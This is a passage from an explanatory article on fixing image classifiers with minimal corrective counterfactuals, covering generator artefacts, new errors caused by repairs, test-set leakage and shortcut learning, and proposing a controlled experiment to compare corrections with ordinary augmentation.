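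Realistic corrections have a similar problem if the generator leaves traces. When most of the generated images are 5s, the network can learn to treat the generator's slightly smooth strokes as a sign of a 5. One precaution is to pass unaltered images of every class through the generator and add the results to the training set. In the photograph experiment, the same program edited both the training and the test images, so part of the improvement on edited photographs may come from the network getting used to that program's traces. The generators in the 2026 study had a different limitation, because they learned from the same biased collections as the classifiers and had only a few examples of the rare groups to imitate.

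Fixing one error can also cause others. In the four-pixel example, someone might conclude from the L1 correction that the classifier should give the first pixel more weight. That pixel has a value of only 0.2, so its weight would have to rise from 2 to 4.5 to close the gap of 0.5. But if an image from the other class has a first pixel of 0.9 and a lead of 1.0 for the right label, the new weight shifts its scores by 2.25 toward the wrong label, and the classifier gets it wrong. Something similar happened when Delzer and Bender applied DFR to the symmetric blond-hair images. Average accuracy over the groups rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, while accuracy on the worst group fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

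Images used to repair a classifier can't also be used to test the repair. The digit classifier in Delaney and colleagues' experiment misread 107 test images. Training it on those images could raise its accuracy on the same test set to nearly 100% without making it better at reading new handwriting. The same problem arises when researchers use test results to choose between versions of a network. Teney and colleagues say this was done for most methods tested on one popular question-answering benchmark.

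A fresh test set won't show that the classifier relies on a shortcut if the same shortcut works on that set. Before repair, the classifier for the symmetric squares got 97.5% of its validation images right, because the background matched the class in nearly all of them. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each group, it got 51.1% right.

### Has anyone tested minimal corrections on their own?

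None of these studies separates the effect of minimal corrective counterfactuals from that of ordinary augmentation, which adds training images made by, for example, shifting, rotating or recolouring existing ones. The photograph experiment uses random pairs to isolate the value of the pairing, but its counterfactuals are photographs with an object removed. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues control well for the generator by including a rival method that makes random variations with the same diffusion model, but the images from their own method aren't corrections. The 2026 study doesn't compare its method with ordinary augmentation.

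A direct test would collect misclassified images that belong to neither the training set nor the test set, and train several copies of the classifier further from the same starting point:

- one on the misclassified originals with their true labels;
- one on the originals and ordinary variations of them;
- one on the originals and copies with random perturbations, as large as the corrective ones;
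- one on the originals and their minimal corrections.

Every copy of the classifier would need the same number of training steps, and the last three would need the same number of added images. The corrections would have to reduce errors on new images more than the variations and random perturbations do. Running the test once with faint pixel corrections and once with strokes drawn by people would also show whether it matters that a person can recognise the change.
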